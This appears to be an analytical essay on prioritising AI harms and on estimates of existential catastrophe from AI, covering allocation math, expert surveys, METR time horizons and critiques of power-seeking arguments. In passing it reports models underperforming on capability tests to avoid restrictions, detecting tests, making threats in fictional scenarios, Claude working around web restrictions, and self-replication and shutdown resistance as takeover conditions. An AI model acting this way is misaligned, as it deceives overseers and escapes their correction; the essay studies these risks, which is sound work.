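The paper notes that governance resources and public attention are limited, and it sets priorities with a grid of urgency and potential consequences. Urgency increases with how often a harm already occurs, how fast it can spread and how little time remains to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how many people the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. The paper sets no numerical thresholds.

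| | Localised consequences | Widespread consequences |
|---|---|---|
| High urgency | Rapid response: share reports, contain the harm, warn and help those affected | Safeguards before deployment: test for dangerous capabilities, restrict or postpone release, keep ways to intervene |
| Lower urgency | Routine management: quality checks, human review, user feedback | Long-term monitoring: track effects on different groups and adjust how people use AI |

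The grid sorts situations, so two cases of the same kind of harm can fall in different cells. A wave of cloned-voice calls needs a rapid response, while an AI office assistant that misfiles a few invoices needs only routine checks.

The effect of AI on schooling suits long-term monitoring. In an experiment that the World Internet Conference cites, nearly 1,000 secondary-school students practised mathematics, some with an AI tutor that could give them the answers. Those students did better while practising, but once they lost access to the tutor, they scored about 17% lower in exams than students who had never used AI. This kind of damage builds up slowly enough for schools to notice it and change how students use the tool.

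The paper puts advances that could lead to superintelligence under safeguards before deployment, and it urges caution in research and use until developers have established adequate safety and control. That cell is in the high-urgency row, although the paper ranks other dangers as more pressing, because its definition of urgency includes both present harm and the time left to intervene. Superintelligence has not harmed anyone so far, but there may be little time to intervene. A reader who thinks there is plenty of time could move it down to long-term monitoring, and would then recommend tracking it instead of holding back. The grid has no thresholds, so it cannot show which placement is right.

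The grid also has no axis for probability. A likely danger and a far-fetched one share a cell if they would be equally fast and equally hard to reverse. The grid's main advantage is that it matches each situation to a kind of response, so nobody has to decide whether a fraud hotline is more important than a test for dangerous capabilities. But both still need money, and the grid gives no way to divide it.

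### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose we have 100 researchers to divide between two risks, with expected harms of 90 and 10 in some common unit. Suppose also that x researchers working on risk i prevent D_i × ln(x) of harm, where D_i is the expected harm from that risk and ln is the natural logarithm.

The logarithm means that each doubling of effort prevents the same amount, so going from 10 researchers to 20 achieves as much as going from 40 to 80. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that the expected benefits of research often grow roughly like this when nobody knows how hard the problem is. If the problem might take ten people or ten thousand, each doubling has a similar chance of being the one that solves it.

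Comparing marginal benefits gives the best split. The derivative of D_i × ln(x) is D_i/x, which is roughly the harm that one more researcher would prevent. With 50 people on each risk, one more would prevent about 90/50 = 1.8 units of harm on the larger risk but only 10/50 = 0.2 on the smaller, so someone should move from the smaller risk to the larger. *Concave and convex altruism* gives the general rule for diminishing returns, which is to spend on the option with the best marginal return until another option has a better one.

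Moving people stops helping when the marginal benefits are equal. Call their common value m:

D₁/x₁ = D₂/x₂ = m, so x₁ = D₁/m and x₂ = D₂/m.

The two groups must add up to the whole budget B, which means that m = (D₁ + D₂)/B. Substituting this gives

x₁ = B × D₁/(D₁ + D₂), and likewise for x₂.

With more than two risks, risk i gets a share equal to D_i divided by the sum of all the D values. In the example, 90 researchers work on the larger risk and 10 on the smaller.

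Now suppose that each doubling of effort on the larger risk prevents only a tenth as much harm as before. Its D falls from 90 to 9, and the researchers are split 9 to 10, with about 47% working on the larger risk and 53% on the smaller one, although the expected harm from the larger risk is still nine times as great.

"A tenth as effective" has to mean that the same number of researchers produces a tenth of the benefit. If the work instead took ten times as many researchers to produce the same benefit, the split would not change. Since ln(x/10) equals ln(x) minus a constant, one more researcher would add just as much as before. This is a peculiarity of the logarithm, and a good reason to check the formula's assumptions before applying it.

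The formula breaks down at both high and low effort. Taken literally, it implies that 90 researchers would prevent about 405 units of harm from a risk that has only 90. Multiplying both benefits by the same small constant fixes this without changing the split. At zero effort the logarithm is minus infinity, so the formula assigns some effort to even the most trivial risk.

The shape of the returns curve matters even more. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* notes that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, tends to assume logarithmic returns by default. But in 2021 the funder modelled the returns of GiveWell, which recommends charities, as diminishing more slowly. On that curve the marginal benefit is D_i/x^0.375, so the best shares are proportional to D_i raised to the power 1/0.375, or about 2.67. There is no particular reason to think AI research follows GiveWell's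 curve, but using it in the invented example shows how much the best shares depend on the choice of curve.

| How returns diminish | Effectiveness of effort on the larger risk | Share for the larger risk | Share for the smaller risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmically | Equal | 90% | 10% |
| Logarithmically | A tenth | 47% | 53% |
| More slowly, as for GiveWell | Equal | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| More slowly, as for GiveWell | A tenth | 43% | 57% |

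The rule also assumes that work on one risk does not reduce the other. That is doubtful for AI, since a better way to detect deceptive models might help against both fraud and takeover. *When causes multiply* describes a model in which two inputs multiply instead of adding up. The best split between them then follows the ratio of their elasticities, where an input's elasticity is the percentage by which the result improves when that input grows by 1%. The shares have the same form as before, but they no longer depend on expected harm alone.

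The formula divides everyone's combined effort, not just one funder's. If 30 researchers already worked on the larger risk and 60 on the smaller, a foundation that could hire ten more should put all ten on the larger one, even though its ideal share of the total is 90%. An extra person there would prevent 90/30 = 3 units of harm, compared with 10/60, or about 0.17, on the smaller risk.

Finally, somebody has to estimate the 90 and the 10. That requires a probability for each risk and a common unit for harms as different as extinction and lost wages. Putting a money value on extinction is itself controversial.

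### Why an introduction is not a budget

An introduction is meant to help readers understand, so it should give more of its limited pages to risks that take longer to explain. Most people grasp at once that a bank's software might reject too many applicants from poor districts. But the claim that an AI system might resist shutdown without being asked to sounds like science fiction until the writer explains how misalignment could lead to it.

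This takes a page or two even if the writer thinks the outcome is very unlikely. A sceptic may need more space than a believer, because she has to set out the argument fairly before showing what is wrong with it.

The value of additional pages does not follow a logarithmic curve either, because the first pages are not always the most valuable. Half an explanation of misalignment can be worse than none, since it may leave readers thinking the worry is about robots that hate people. Once readers understand the mechanism, a fourth takeover scenario adds little.

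What readers already know matters just as much. Fraud investigators do not need to be told how voice cloning works, but they may need an explanation of biased hiring software. A general reader has probably seen a deepfake but may never have heard of a government agency that ruined families with risk scores. Some present-day harms are unfamiliar, and a writer who assumes readers know them all will shorten the wrong passages.

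A risk's importance still affects how much space it gets, because it determines whether the risk is worth explaining and how much evidence and discussion of remedies should follow the explanation. But it is a mistake to infer the writer's estimate of expected harm directly from the page count.

### Two opposite errors

An invented town of 10,000 people lies below an old dam. Engineers estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that the dam will collapse and kill everyone, so the expected toll is ten deaths a year. A road crossing kills two people a year, and loose paving slabs break a few ankles.

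If the council divides its safety money equally between the dam, the crossing and the paving because all three are on its list, it is treating unequal risks as equal. A text makes the same error when it gives unequal risks equal space. The result then depends on how the writer draws up the list, even though the division looks fair. An overview with ten chapters on ten harms gives existential risk a tenth of the space. If the author merges the other nine into "present-day harms", existential risk gets half, although the dangers are the same.

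Equal space can therefore give existential risk too much room or too little. A tenth of the account is too little if the chance of a takeover is anywhere near Christiano's estimate of about 50%, and far too much if it is one in a trillion. The mistake is to divide the space equally without considering how large each risk is. Two risks can still deserve the same number of pages, for example because the smaller one is harder to explain.

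The council makes the opposite error if it ignores the dam because it has stood for a century. This is **neglect of a small probability of a vast loss**, which means treating "unlikely" as "impossible". The mistake is hard to recognize from experience, because the council will look sensible in 999 years out of 1,000. Yet the town has a nearly 5% chance of being destroyed within fifty years. A writer who ranks AI harms purely by recorded incidents makes the same error, because an existential catastrophe cannot be recorded before it happens.

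A report can avoid neglecting serious risks without giving a chapter to every imaginable disaster. A council might take the risk of a dam failing seriously because engineers have inspected the concrete and know how often similar dams fail. Nobody has a comparable failure rate for superintelligent AI, so people who agree about the dam can still disagree about whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is small, large or negligible.

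## How likely an existential catastrophe from AI is

No AI system has ever permanently escaped human control, so researchers have judged how likely an existential catastrophe is either by estimating the probability of each step that would lead to one or by asking experts. The estimates range from a small fraction of 1% to about 50%, but much of that spread comes from people answering different questions.

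### Four conditions

Bengio and colleagues set three conditions for a loss of control: capability, propensity and opportunity. An existential catastrophe also requires that people fail to correct the problem in time. Their definition partly covers this, since regaining control has to be impossible or extremely costly. This fourth condition is still worth listing separately, because many sceptics accept that AI systems will misbehave but expect people to catch the misbehaviour.

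If each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold, the chance of all four is their product:

P(catastrophe) = P(capability) × P(propensity) × P(opportunity) × P(no correction in time)

Someone who gives each of the four conditions an 80% chance gets an overall probability of 41%. At 50% each the result is about 6%, and at 20% each it is 0.16%. Two people whose estimates differ by a factor of four at each step, a fairly ordinary disagreement about the future of a technology, can therefore reach overall probabilities that differ by a factor of 256.

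Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, also warns that multiplying guessed probabilities in the formula can mislead, because the uncertainties may be linked. Suppose AI companies are equally likely to turn out careful or careless. If they are careless, propensity, opportunity and failure to correct each have an 80% chance, and if they are careful, each has a 20% chance. Someone who averages first will put each condition at 50% and multiply to get 12.5%. The correct method is to multiply within each case, which gives 51.2% and 0.8%, and then average the results to get 26%. The first figure is too low because a company careless enough to build a dangerous system is also more likely to be careless about where it runs.

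### Capability

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the capabilities needed to escape human control, but not at levels that would enable them to do so. A system would probably have to carry out long plans by itself, deceive people, avoid monitoring and keep running when somebody tried to switch it off, and it would have to combine these abilities in the real world. AI agents at the time could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but they lost track of what they were doing on longer tasks. They also failed at key steps in copying themselves to new computers, such as passing a cloud company's identity checks.

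Agents now manage much longer tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. The half-hour figure from February is not directly comparable with the 27 hours because it required more reliable success. The growth rates are easier to compare. Bengio and colleagues reported that the horizon had doubled every seven months on average since 2019, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. METR's latest figure is a doubling every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

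AI models have also quickly become better at cyberattacks. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the simulated company network in the institute's hardest test, without human help, in every run that finished. A model first completed the institute's simulated attack on a small company in April, but that network was weakly defended. Zero Energy has stronger defences, and its builders did not plant a way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. However, the conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra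 access at the start.

A system that resisted shutdown would probably need to break into computers, so this result is directly relevant to loss of control. But the models attacked because the testers told them to, and they did not have to keep control of the network once its owners wanted it back.

The time horizons may also not carry over to less tidy work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did much worse on METR's tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

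*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

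*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of AI time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete at a given success rate, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap matters a lot for estimating the risk of existential catastrophe, because taking control from humanity would be about as messy as real-world work can get.

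The February judgement that long autonomous operation was "not yet feasible" is therefore out of date for well-specified software tasks. It may still be right for a long campaign that people are actively trying to stop. Experts have not agreed on which capabilities would be enough for a loss of control, so no test result could show that a model has just acquired them.

### Propensity

A system that could undermine human control might never try. Some AI systems already act against their developers' intentions in small ways, as Claude did when it worked around restrictions on real websites. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether such behaviour is an early sign of anything that could contribute to a loss of control. They also cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in the feedback that trains them. A person could also instruct a system to undermine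 human control, out of malice or because they believed AI systems should be free.

Models now regularly detect when they are being tested. This weakens the evidence from good behaviour in tests, because a model may behave differently when it doesn't detect one. Measures of capability can also be affected. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Developers have found ways to reduce this kind of behaviour, but not to eliminate it.

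A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is, because it may act out the story the scenario seems to set up. This may partly explain the threats that models made in Anthropic's tests set in fictional companies. So a writer should not treat a clean test result as proof of safety, or an alarming one as a direct measure of what the model would do in real use.

### Opportunity and correction

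Bengio and colleagues write that the risk from a deployed AI depends partly on how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI can act through, and what it has permission to do. An agent that manages a cloud company's servers, for example, has many more chances to copy itself to other machines than a customer service chatbot does.

People control this condition more directly than the others, since they can refuse to connect a system to a power grid even if they don't understand how the system works. But such limits cost money, and competing companies are under pressure to loosen them.

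AI research is an especially important deployment of AI because it can also reduce the time available to correct mistakes. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the findings of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). By its account, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If progress continued at twice the historical rate, capabilities that would have taken two years to arrive would take one, and work on controlling them would have to double its pace to keep up.

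After METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. The estimate is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Optimists and pessimists may disagree mainly about whether people could correct a failure in time. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. The guests disagreed mainly because they had different forecasts and different beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the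 technology, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures.

LeCun expects AI to develop gradually and people to find countermeasures to each new danger, as they have throughout history. Yampolskiy compares safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine because the software would have to stay flawless for a century or more, and humanity would get no second chance if it failed.

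Both arguments are weaker than they sound. People developed past countermeasures after surviving earlier failures, so that history can't show what happens when nobody can recover from the first failure. Yampolskiy argues that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, which could be true even if the chance of disaster were one in a million.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Asking experts avoids the need to agree on a single chain of steps. The most detailed recent attempt is the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, published in June 2026. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

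For each of 24 risks, the experts who claimed knowledge of it spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. As well as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, "catastrophic" could mean civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democracy. The experts did this for both scenarios, with and without new precautions. These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

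| Risk | Mean severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 without new precautions | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive races | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems with abilities such as deception or self-replication, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. It overlaps with the category "weapons and cyberattacks", since an AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon could belong to both.

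The five averages lie within 0.05 of each other, so the ranking depends on whether one looks at average severity or at the chance of catastrophe. These can differ because different distributions of estimates can have the same average. If one expert divides her points equally between levels 3 and 4, and another divides his equally among levels 2, 3, 4 and 5, both average 3.5, but she gives a catastrophe no chance and he gives it 25%.

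Misalignment ranked below false information on average severity and did not make the top five. Yet the experts gave it a higher chance of causing a catastrophe without precautions, about 17%, which fell to 9% with precautions. Which of the two risks looks more serious therefore depends on whether they are ranked by average severity or by the chance of catastrophe.

These percentages are estimates of catastrophe, not extinction. A financial loss of $100 billion, less than a thousandth of the world's annual economic output, would count as a catastrophe even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. They admit that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equally severe. A permanent authoritarian regime, for instance, might be closer in severity to a hundred million deaths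 than to one million.

Adding up the 24 risks would also be a mistake. Eighteen of them had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new precautions. If 18 independent risks had exactly a 10% chance each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but if all 18 depended on the same event, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined probability, but they say the outcomes are probably correlated.

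The choice of respondents could have raised the figures. They were specialists in AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts, and some had nominated themselves. Only 20% of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey, and people who expect nothing bad to happen may be less willing to fill in a long questionnaire about disasters. Each expert rated only risks within their own field, which may especially worry them. As few as 34 people rated some of the risks, and 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

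Saeri and colleagues describe the results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is a loose standard, since estimates of 2% and 20% would count as consistent.

### Estimates of different events

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought specialists together with "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, and had them try to change one another's minds. The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI this century was roughly 3%, which is the figure Saeri and colleagues cite. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Estimates of the chance of a disaster by 2030 that would kill more than 800 million people ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

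In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5%. Among participants asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from a failure to control AI, the median was 10%. These estimates are inconsistent, since one cause of an outcome cannot be more likely than the outcome. Different people answered the two questions, and the wording apparently affected their answers.

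The newest panel figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which reports that experts gave an "AI-related catastrophe" a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. The institute quotes these figures without saying how much damage would count as a catastrophe. They imply slightly less than 0.1 percentage points of risk a year both before and after 2030, so the experts do not seem to expect the annual risk to rise sharply when much more capable systems arrive.

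| Source | Event | By when | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | AI specialists; superforecasters | 3%; 0.38% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | AI disaster killing over 800 million people | 2030 | Tournament participants | 0.01% to 0.35% |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent loss of power | No date | Researchers who had published on AI | Median 5% |
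| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm | 2030 | Self-described experts on each risk | 21.5% for dangerous capabilities |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | "AI-related catastrophe" | 2030; 2050 | Expert panel | 0.3%; 2% |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | 2036 | One researcher at Anthropic | Over 10% |

For 2030, the Delphi figure is about 60 times the tournament's highest. The death toll required for a disaster to count was 800 times as high in the tournament as in the Delphi study, which could easily explain much of the gap. The respondents and dates also differ.

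Hubinger's estimate was misquoted a week after it was posted. The original post, reproduced in Marcus (2026), *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, restated this as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030", which shortens the period by about six years. Paul Christiano's figure of about a half would be just as easy to misquote, since he was talking about a takeover that some or most people might survive.

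The Forecasting Research Institute has also started to collect predictions from AI models. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard for which several models search the web every week and estimate the chance of various catastrophes, and how the risk would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. The best models now approach superforecasters' accuracy on a benchmark of forecasting questions. The dashboard is useful for watching how estimates respond to news, but the benchmark can only score questions whose outcomes are known. The models have also presumably read the human estimates in the table, so their agreement with people would be weak extra evidence.

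Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This doesn't show how likely they think an existential catastrophe is, because a researcher could favour either policy with an estimate of 1% or 50%.

### No base rate and self-selected experts

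Human extinction from AI has no base rate (how often something has happened in similar cases), so critics conclude that the percentages given for its likelihood are invented. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit of making up a number when the question gets too complicated. Shendruk objects that a figure such as 10% "sounds scientific" although no data support it.

Critics of the 10% estimate are right that it isn't a measurement, but the same is true of a confident 0.1%. Davila Montenegro replies that researchers can still investigate mechanisms, test components and ask experts when they have no historical frequency to rely on. He adds that a credible forecast should include its assumptions and the observations that would change it.

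Hubinger's post does poorly by this standard. It gives one reason, that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence, but doesn't explain how that would lead to everyone's death. The Delphi study does better because the experts had to respond to defined thresholds and could record their reasons. But an average over many experts who imagined different disasters doesn't rest on a single set of assumptions.

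People who give high estimates often chose to work on AI risk because they were already worried about it. This alone does not make them wrong, since volcanologists choose their subject too. But volcanologists can keep checking their forecasts against eruptions, while estimates of extinction have no comparable test. Marcus also doubts that people who build AI systems have much expertise in how the rest of the world works, and surviving an attack by machines would depend on such expertise at least as much as on computer science.

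Superforecasters avoid some of these problems because they did not take up forecasting out of fear of AI. But their record comes mostly from questions that resolved within a year or two, such as elections. It shows good judgement about ordinary events, though they may be too confident that drastic change won't happen. I would give their low estimates real weight, but I would not conclude from their record that 0.38% is closer to the truth than 3%.

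### The critique of the power-seeking argument

Many high estimates rely on the idea that advanced AI systems would seek power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of this argument. Its first premises are that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that people will have strong incentives to do so. Another is that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. The remaining premises are that some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people, that this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all power, and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe.

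Thorstad disputes the argument that the agents will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He accepts that power often helps, but argues that this does not mean an agent will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

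A misaligned system would not necessarily disempower people. One that valued green tea slightly too highly, for example, would be harmless. The argument for existential catastrophe depends on systems that give far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or so much weight to another goal that it outweighs everything else.

Defenders often illustrate such systems with a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to speed up its trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this, and its reply was that it would not, since the aim was to save lives without unnecessary harm. He argues that systems with this much moral understanding are unlikely to take a crude instruction so literally. He also expects goals to go wrong less often as training covers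 more situations. For example, an agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests had been trained only on a simple game.

Thorstad also rejects a mathematical version of the argument. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a certain sense, most possible reward functions favour keeping one's options open, and being shut down removes options. But developers do not pick a system's goals at random from all possible goals, so the share of possible reward functions with this property is weak evidence about the systems they will build.

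Thorstad has found a real gap in the argument, since the usefulness of power does not imply that AI will take over. His experiment with GPT-4o is much less convincing. It shows that a model can state the right answer, but people often do things they know are wrong, and a model that recognises tests may answer a hypothetical question very differently from how it would act. Claude could presumably have explained why its web restrictions existed, and it worked around them anyway. Those violations were tiny, so they do not show a willingness to disempower anyone, but they do show that a model can understand a rule and still break it.

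Defenders can also point out that Carlsmith needs only some systems to seek power, while the thesis Thorstad disputes is about a wide range of them. One badly misaligned model might be enough to cause a catastrophe if a company ran a million copies of it. But defenders would then have to explain why that particular model would turn out so badly, which the general claim about power was supposed to explain.

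Thorstad's critique is a good reason to lower the probability of the propensity condition, at least for people who had accepted the argument he criticizes. It doesn't justify a probability near zero, because he argues that the leading arguments fail to establish the danger, and the danger could be real even if they do fail.

### Paths to extinction and "normal technology"

Marcus argues that even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how they would kill every human, and he says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation. He grants that AI already causes harm and poses many real risks.

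This is a strong objection to confident talk of extinction. Humans live on every continent, including in places with few computers, and eliminating them would take more than winning a war. But an existential catastrophe does not require extinction. If AI systems permanently controlled what happened on Earth and left a billion people alive, Marcus's question would have no bearing on whether humanity had lost its future prospects. A writer who quotes an extinction estimate therefore has to defend the further claim that humans would die out, which a writer discussing permanent loss of control can leave out.

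The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden takeover. They describe AI as a "normal technology", comparable with electricity, and expect its enormous effects to take decades because organisations are slow to change how they work. If they are right, people will find most faults while the damage is still limited. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts are similarly sceptical, because they think AI systems will never gain the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour.

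Some of the 2026 evidence fits this view. Models remain weak at tasks that require judgement, which did not surprise Kapoor, and Naam's figures suggest that models find real work inside AI companies much harder than benchmarks. Other evidence does not fit it well. New models compromised the Security Institute's hardest network the first time the institute tested them on it, and Bengio and colleagues note that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer.

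The "normal technology" view is weakest where AI speeds up AI research. A hospital may need ten years to reorganise around a new tool, but an AI company can give a new model to its own researchers the same day. Slow change in the rest of the economy would do little to delay more capable systems. It could still limit the harm, since a system with no role in hospitals, banks or power grids would have fewer opportunities to cause it. The view is therefore more convincing about the opportunities for harm and the chance to correct mistakes than about how capable AI will become.

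### What the numbers can bear

These estimates are most useful for comparisons within one study, where the same people answered similar questions. For example, the Delphi experts thought precautions would roughly halve the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, which is informative even if their estimates with and without precautions are both too high. Repeating a question can also show whether opinion is changing. But the half-point gap between dangerous capabilities and weapons is not meaningful. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, reflects how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. It does not account for the possibility that the experts as a group are wrong.

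Converting a catastrophe figure into an extinction figure requires an estimate of how many catastrophes would end in extinction, which Saeri and colleagues do not give. The 21.5% would imply about a 2% chance of extinction if one in ten did, but about 0.002% if one in ten thousand did. Averaging the results in the table would not help either, because they refer to different events and the average would not be the probability of any of them.

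The estimates show that groups who have studied the question rarely treat the risk as negligible. Even the superforecasters' median for extinction this century is about one in 260. But the estimates don't support calling any single percentage the scientific consensus, and "experts say there is a 10% chance that AI will kill us all" is a false description of the evidence.

An estimate is more useful when the person giving it says what it depends on. If someone gave a low probability in February 2026 because agents could not handle long tasks, they should have raised it by December. Someone whoGave the same estimate because they expected people to notice and fix failures in time has had much less reason to change it, although METR's estimate of faster AI research should worry them.

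## The argument from expected harm

People insure their houses although most houses never burn down, because they could not afford to lose one. The argument from expected harm applies similar reasoning to AI, and concludes that existential risk deserves a lot of weight even if a catastrophe is fairly unlikely. It has four premises:

1. The probability of an existential catastrophe from AI is not negligible.
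2. The loss would dwarf other losses.
3. Effort can lower the probability.
4. Weight should follow expected harm and marginal benefit.

How high the probability of catastrophe has to be for the argument to work depends on whether it counts everyone who might live in the future or only people who are alive now. If a catastrophe would mean the loss of trillions of lives, a chance of one in 100,000 is more than enough. If it would kill eight billion people, a programme that is well worth its cost at a 5% risk may not be at 0.01%. Thorstad's doubts about power-seeking AI are a reason to lower the estimate, so they do more to weaken the version that counts only people alive now.

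### Counting future generations

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all future human lives. Bostrom argued in 2013 that even an extremely small reduction in extinction risk therefore has very high expected value, and Ord makes a similar case in *The Precipice*.

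Greaves and MacAskill (2021) quantify this argument in *The case for strong longtermism*. Strong longtermism goes further than longtermism by holding that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. Greaves and MacAskill's benchmark for helping people in the near future is mosquito nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of those catastrophes. The spending would cut the risk by at least 0.1% × 1%, or one in 100,000. If 100 trillion (10¹⁴) people would otherwise live in the future, that reduction is at least as valuable as saving a billion lives, or 100 lives for every $100.

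| Expected number of future people | What the estimate allows for | Lives saved per $100 of AI safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | A million years on Earth, with ten billion people per century | 100 |
| 10¹⁸ | A one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system | 1 million |
| 10²⁴ | Small chances of settling the galaxy or creating conscious digital minds | 1 trillion |

Even on the lowest estimate, AI safety is 4,000 times as effective as mosquito nets. The estimates differ so much because the largest imaginable futures dominate the average. A 0.01% chance that humans fill the Milky Way would by itself add at least 10³² people to the expected total.

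### Discounting and people who never exist

A person with a positive rate of pure time preference values a benefit less merely because it comes later. At a rate of 1% a year, a life five centuries from now counts for less than a hundredth of a life today. If population stayed constant, all future lives together would count for about as much as one century of undiscounted lives, or roughly ten billion lives instead of 100 trillion. On Greaves and MacAskill's other assumptions, $100 of AI safety work would then save only 0.01 lives, fewer than $100 of mosquito nets would save.

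Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount rate on future welfare defeats their argument, but they reply that almost all moral philosophers think the rate should be zero. It does seem odd to say that a child's pain matters less because she was born in a later century. Economists are more divided, and only 38% of specialists in one survey favoured a zero rate. Governments also discount because money spent now could have earned a return elsewhere, but this is no reason to think that later people matter less.

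An objection from population ethics is harder to answer. On "person-affecting" views, roughly, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but the people who were never born would lose nothing, because they would never exist.

At first, many people don't seem to think extinction is uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. In one survey, only 23% said it was. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future lives would be much better than today's. A writer therefore cannot assume that readers already share Parfit's judgement, though the survey does not show which answer is right.

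Greaves and MacAskill point out that people or other conscious beings might still exist after an AI catastrophe. A dictator could pass power to an AI system that enforced his ideology indefinitely, or a misaligned system could run a civilisation of conscious AI workers. A huge population would exist with or without such a catastrophe, but the catastrophe would make its lives worse. On most person-affecting views, improving those lives can count as good, although some rule out comparing outcomes that contain different people. This reply supports the concern about permanent dystopia, but not the usual version of the argument, that extinction itself is astronomically bad.

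### A future that stays dangerous

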